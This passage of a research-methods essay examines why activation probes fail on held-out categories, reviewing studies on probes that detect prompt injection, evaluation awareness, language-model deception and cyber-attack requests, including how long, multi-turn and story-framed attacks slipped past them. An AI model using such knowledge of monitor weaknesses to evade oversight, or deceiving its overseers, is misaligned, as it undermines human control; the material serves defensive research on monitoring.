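Which probe looks better depends on how the threshold is set. Kale and Vishwanath measured the share of attacks that had fooled the agent that each probe would have stopped. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the probes trained with matched negatives would have stopped 82% and the standard probes 80%. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the new application itself, the figures were 74% and 87%. Thresholds this strict lie above the scores of most clean twins, so any probe will rarely raise a false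 alarm on them.

The probe with matched negatives also performs very differently across models. When its threshold flags 5% of clean twins, it catches 96% of attacks in new applications on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

One remaining gap in the data is that the attacks come in six templates, but the harmless look-alikes used in training come in only one. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of the other templates, the probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the template used for the harmless training examples. After training on the standard data, the probe flagged 92%, so the benefit of training on the look-alikes partly extended to the other templates.

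The other gap is in the attacker's request. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account within each application, such as a single bank account number for all attacks on the bank. The number appears in the attack but not in its clean twin or look-alike, so a probe could learn the number and pass every comparison in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath mention this possibility and note that new applications share none of these accounts. The AUROC against twins was 0.92 in new applications, compared with 0.98 in familiar ones. Some of that difference may come from the account numbers, but new tools and tasks could also explain it. Giving each attack a fresh account number within the familiar applications would show whether the probe relies on the reused numbers.

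### Crossing format with context

Matched negatives usually change one thing about a positive example, whereas a crossed design includes every combination of two or more factors. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a crossed design to examine probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested or used.

Researchers often train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts. The two differ in context (a test or real use) and in format, since many benchmark questions have a rigid layout with lettered options. Devbunova added the two missing combinations of context and format. For test prompts in a casual format, the study uses the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. For real-use prompts in benchmark format, it uses chat prompts that a language model rewrote as exam questions.

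The standard probe trained on only the first and third rows of this table, and the "paired" probe trained on all four. The figures show how often each probe, on Llama-3.1-8B, answered "evaluation":

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual openings | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
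| Chat prompts | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as exam questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications match format almost perfectly and don't depend on context. When the chat prompts were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as "use", so formal language isn't the cue. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat prompts used to train the standard probe.

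The 94.5% may not all be errors. The rewritten prompts are labeled "use" because of where they came from, but a person shown a multiple-choice question with four lettered options might well guess that it belonged to a test, and nothing in the rewritten text would indicate otherwise. The result shows what the standard probe responds to, but a sensible judgment based on the text might give the same answer.

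Devbunova also claims that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept" of context, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the first claim. The probe was trained on a random 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the other 20%, so the same sources supplied both sets. Each source has only one label, so a lookup classifier that recognised MuTual, the original benchmarks, the chat prompts and the rewriting model's style would score 100% without learning the concept of an evaluation.

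The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which removes the reasoning task that made it a test, and describes the resulting prompts as an approximation. The opening line of a conversation gives little sign of an evaluation, but it can still show that the prompt came from MuTual, whose openings are also shorter than the other prompts.

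In the one test on new sources, Devbunova gave both probes 920 harmful requests from the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". Devbunova concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the paired probe hadn't learned a general concept of evaluation, but it isn't decisive, because a bare harmful request could equally come from a real user.

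Holding out one source wouldn't work with this dataset. Without MuTual, every casual prompt in the training data would be labelled "use", and format would predict the label again. The design needs at least two sources for each combination, so that one can go into the test set while the other keeps format and context separate in training.

### Every template for both labels

For the bank notes, these studies support a simple rule for the designer: use every template for both labels, and vary one factor at a time. The invoice template should produce equal numbers of confirmations and denials, and half of each should open with "Alert raised on". The note about Harlow Joinery then has four versions:

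| Opening | Supplier's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Alert raised on 3 May." | Denied the change | Fraud |
| "Alert raised on 3 May." | Confirmed the change | Not fraud |
| None | Denied the change | Fraud |
| None | Confirmed the change | Not fraud |

The phrase now appears in half of the fraudulent notes and half of the innocent ones, so a classifier that checks only for the phrase gets an AUROC of 0.5. The template-only accuracy is also 50%. If adding the opening changes a classifier's score while the reply stays the same, the opening caused the change. In the original dataset, a difference in score might come from the opening, the reply or anything else that differs between the templates.

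All four versions should be on the same side of any split. Kale and Vishwanath similarly left out test attacks that shared a clean twin with a training attack, so that no probe was tested on a harmless case it had been trained on.

The reply needs some variety, or the word "denied" will reveal the label, as the account number does in AgentDojo. The designer can write several wordings for each reply, include negations such as "did not deny", and keep some wordings out of training. Someone else could write some of the templates for both labels, to provide the second source that Devbunova's design lacks.

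Crossing controls only the factors the designer has thought of, and each new factor with two values doubles the number of versions. Crossing the opening, the reply and the length of the note gives eight versions of each note. Twenty-four templates with six sets of names and amounts each would give 1,152 notes, slightly fewer than the 1,200 in the original dataset.

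## Low scores on an unseen category that have other causes

A classifier can use the evidence correctly in three categories and still fail on an unseen fourth. In Fomin's study of malicious prompts, removing the features he had flagged as shortcuts barely changed the scores on held-out datasets, so those features may not explain why the scores were low. Other possible causes of a low score include a badly placed threshold and a smaller training set.

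*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels. Ten-page invoice notes would be different inputs. If the same facts count as fraud in the romance notes but not in the invoice notes, the relation has changed. Measuring the second part requires inputs that could occur in either category, and two kinds of fraud may share few of them.

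### Evidence that differs between categories

In the bank notes, the evidence of invoice redirection is a supplier's reply, while the evidence of account takeover is a customer's statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that deception by language models varies in a similar way.

In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B was told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given a factual statement as if it were the model's own answer. A linear probe was trained to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model had received. The statements were the same under both instructions, so their content couldn't reveal the label. Rewording the instructions produced separate probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery.

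On ten existing deception datasets, the general probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and picking the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the probes after seeing the scores. But the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

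Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three of the 16 probes for 8 of the 16 types, while random ranking would put it there for about three. It beat the general probe for 12. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also scored highly, which they take as a sign that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. They made the test sets by telling the model to deceive in a particular way, so a matching probe may partly be detecting the instruction. This is moderate evidence that types of deception differ, but it doesn't show that they have nothing in common.

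Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two settings in Llama-3.1-70B. In one, the system prompt told the model to deceive or to be honest. In the other, it only gave the model a reason to deceive. These are the best results for each pairing:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
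| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

If the two settings were categories in a leave-one-category-out test, instructed deception would score 0.999 and spontaneous deception 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better. A shortcut could produce the same asymmetry, since a probe trained on instructed deception can learn to detect the instruction, which the spontaneous prompts lack. A probe that detected only the instruction would score near chance on spontaneous deception, so the probe that scored 0.918 must have learned something else as well.

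Luikham also trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The probe trained on instructed deception correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous answers, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. Luikham describes this as no better than chance. But the probe mostly predicted "honest", which could also result from a shift in its scores. An AUROC for each type would help distinguish a shift from a failure to recognise the types.

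### The case for narrow prompts

A probe may also fail on a new type of deception because its synthetic training prompts were too alike. Kumar (2026) argues this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using the Gemma 3 models. A probe on the largest model detected instructed lies almost perfectly, but its mean AUROC fell to 0.485 when the system prompt also asked for a style of speech, such as pirate talk or slang. Kumar then added examples in four of the eight styles to the training data. The new probe scored 0.983 on the other four styles, and Kumar concludes that the drop was an artefact of narrow training data.

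The comparison exaggerates the effect of the added styles. The later experiment read the hidden states at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained without any styles already scored 0.921 on the same four:

| Probe on the largest model | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
| No styles in training | 27 | 0.485 |
| No styles in training | 34 | 0.921 |
| Four other styles in training | 34 | 0.983 |

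The added styles therefore account directly for 0.062 of the improvement. They may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose layer 34 during the experiment with styles.

Transfer between types of deception, as distinct from styles, remained poor. A probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, so it mostly ranked them in the wrong order. Retraining probes at the layer best suited to the test data didn't help on average. Kumar didn't test whether adding styles would improve transfer between types.

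*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support for a signal common to several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth. Probes trained on one kind often did badly on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. A low score from training on one category and testing on another therefore doesn't prove that the two lack a common signal. But because the joint probe was trained on every kind, its success doesn't show that it would work on a new one.

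Separating the two explanations would require a dataset with several types of deception, each prompted in several ways by different writers. A researcher could train on some types with one writer's prompts, then add other writers' prompts for the same types while keeping the number of examples fixed. If this raises the score on a held-out type, narrow prompts contributed to the low score. If the score stays low until the training data include the held-out type itself, the evidence of deception probably differs between types. Some examples should come without any instruction to deceive. Kumar also calls for such a dataset, but Smith and colleagues' doubts about labelling deception would apply to it.

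### Situations missing from the training data

A probe can score low on a category that is no harder than the others because the training data contain nothing that would teach the probe to handle it. Checkervarty (2026) studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using probes for whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Each of the 14 test sets represents a different kind of conversation. For example, the high-stakes tests include medical records, talks between doctors and patients, and requests to software tools.

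Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt contained a definition of the property and an example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations. The table gives AUROCs for probes on the hidden states of Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four writing models. The last column gives AUROCs for probes trained and cross-validated on the test sets themselves.

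| Property | Detailed, 10 samples | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 | General, 590 | Trained on test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Follows instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

With detailed prompts, 80 samples are nearly enough for the first two properties. The instruction-following probes gain another 0.13 between 80 and 590 samples, and with two of the four writing models they are still improving at 590. Probes trained on the test sets do equally well on all three properties, so instruction-following isn't harder to read from the hidden states than the other two.

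To find the cause, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation alone, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except the one being tested, which is a leave-one-category-out test. The next table shows how many samples of the tested kind a probe needed to reach half its total improvement, and how much of the improvement remained without any samples of that kind. Each cell gives the median for generated samples, then for real ones.

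| Property | Own-kind samples for half the gain | Gain kept without the kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 90% / 76% |
| Follows instruction | 11 / 17 | 67% / 51% |

Probes learn each kind about equally fast, but training on other kinds is a poorer substitute when the property is instruction-following. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs for generated samples, and 66% for real ones, to this lack of coverage. The sample counts are rough because the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the fitted curves. It is also unclear how widely the pattern holds, since the paper covers only three properties.

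One of the six instruction tests has a problem more like template leakage. Its negative examples are templated refusals of harmless requests, so a probe can learn to recognise a refusal by its wording. A probe trained on real examples of this kind scored near chance on the other five tests. Missing coverage may explain part of this, but a probe that had learned only the wording of refusals would also score near chance.

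For the bank notes, one can check coverage without training on any invoice notes. The check is to train on 300 notes from one category, then 300 spread over two, then 300 spread over three, with the same number of templates each time. If the AUROC on invoice notes rises steadily, the training data probably lacked variety. A rise doesn't rule out shortcuts, though, because variety also makes a shortcut tied to one category less useful.

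### Longer inputs and other changes of form

A change in the length of the inputs can defeat a probe even when the evidence is of the same kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of them without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that bury a harmful request in software code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, with an average of more than 900,000 tokens. This table shows the share of attacks that four of the probes missed:

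| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks told as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

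The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as if the attack weren't there. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token, but it still missed most of the long attacks.

Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the training resources. Averaging the probe's scores within short windows and keeping the highest average worked almost as well without any long training prompts, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Keeping the highest score can also cause many false alarms. One probe that did this caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

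Neither remedy helped much with multi-turn attacks or attacks told as stories. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so poor coverage may be part of the reason. Both kinds of attack are also hard to classify. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, it missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the stories.

All these figures depend on a fixed threshold. The linear probe flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so it may have given every long prompt a low score. An AUROC for long prompts alone would show whether the probe still ranked attacks above harmless ones.

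If the invoice notes are much longer than the others, one can test the effect of length by adding neutral text to notes from familiar categories. If the AUROC on those notes drops as far as it does on invoice notes, length is enough to explain the drop. The neutral text must be the same for fraudulent and innocent notes, or it becomes a shortcut itself.

### Labels that are wrong or follow another rule

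A probe can also do badly because the held-out labels mean something different from the training labels. Luikham labelled instructed answers by the instruction and used a language model to label spontaneous ones. The model's labels matched a human's on 85% of answers for fabrication and 82% for omission.

The two rules can give different labels to the same answer. In Kumar's dataset of factual questions, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, although the system prompt told the model to lie. The probes separated these correct answers from honest ones as accurately as they separated real lies, so they apparently detected the instruction to lie. On a dataset that labels answers by whether they are false, flagging these correct answers would count as false alarms.

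Checkervarty found a similar problem in Ant-HH, a test set for harmful replies. Its labels should depend on the assistant's reply, but a language model that checked them rejected about a sixth, mostly because they reflected the user's request instead. Probes trained on 590 samples from the detailed prompts averaged 0.74 on Ant-HH, compared with at least 0.93 on the other three tests of harmful replies. Yet probes trained on real examples from Ant-HH itself did almost perfectly. A probe can learn whichever rule produced the labels, so a high score within a category doesn't show that its labels are right.

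The same could happen in the bank notes. Suppose the person who labels the invoice notes marks a case "not fraud" if the bank recovered the money, while everyone else marks it "fraud". Of the 150 invoice notes that should be labelled "fraud", 60 mention a recovery and therefore get the wrong label. That leaves 90 notes labelled "fraud" and 210 labelled "not fraud". A classifier that perfectly follows the intended rule gives the 60 mislabelled notes the same high scores as the 90. Its AUROC is

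$$\frac{150 + 0.5 \times 60}{210} = 0.86$$

although it makes no mistakes. To find the problem, someone who can't see the existing labels should apply the written rule to a sample of invoice notes, including those on which the classifier and the labels disagree most strongly.

### An order of checks

When the score on a held-out category is low, the cheapest checks should come first:

1. Calculate the AUROC within each held-out category. If it is high where accuracy is low, the threshold is at fault.
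2. Train a probe within the held-out category, with some of its templates kept for testing. Its score is an upper reference for what a probe of that type can achieve there.
3. Add a few examples from the held-out category to the original training data and test on its remaining templates.
4. Compare the original probe's scores on positive examples and their matched negatives.

If the upper reference is also low, the probe may be reading the wrong layer or tokens, or the labels may be unreliable. Natarajan and colleagues trained such reference probes on 80% of each dataset and scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The general probe averaged 0.689, but the hidden states contained enough information to separate the labels in those nine datasets. The reference probes may have learned shortcuts specific to each dataset, however, which is why step 2 holds out some templates for testing.

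Step 3 comes from Liu, Schwartz and Smith's *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). They studied classifiers that decide how two sentences relate and that did worse when someone added "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training one classifier on 100 examples with this addition closed over 90% of the gap between its original and lowered scores, without reducing the original score. The original training data lacked such sentences, and the classifier could easily learn to handle them. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped, which suggests a weakness in the classifiers themselves.

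A recovery can also come from a new shortcut. On questions that required arithmetic, training on a few examples closed the whole gap, but scores on the original data fell. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of these questions. For example, 95% of those with "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence had the same label.

For the bank notes, step 3 might add 20 invoice notes, half of them fraudulent, from three templates to the training data and test on the other three templates. A control run can add 20 more notes from the familiar categories instead. If only the invoice notes help, the training data may have lacked coverage, the evidence of fraud may differ in invoices, or the invoice labels may follow another rule. A better score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

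Matched negatives can show whether the original probe used the evidence at all. The bank notes would need matched pairs in all four categories, written from templates the probe hasn't seen. If the probe separates the pairs in the three training categories but not in the invoice notes, it learned to use the evidence in the training categories but couldn't apply what it learned to suppliers' replies. If it scores both notes in a pair alike in every category, its high scores on familiar categories came from a shortcut.
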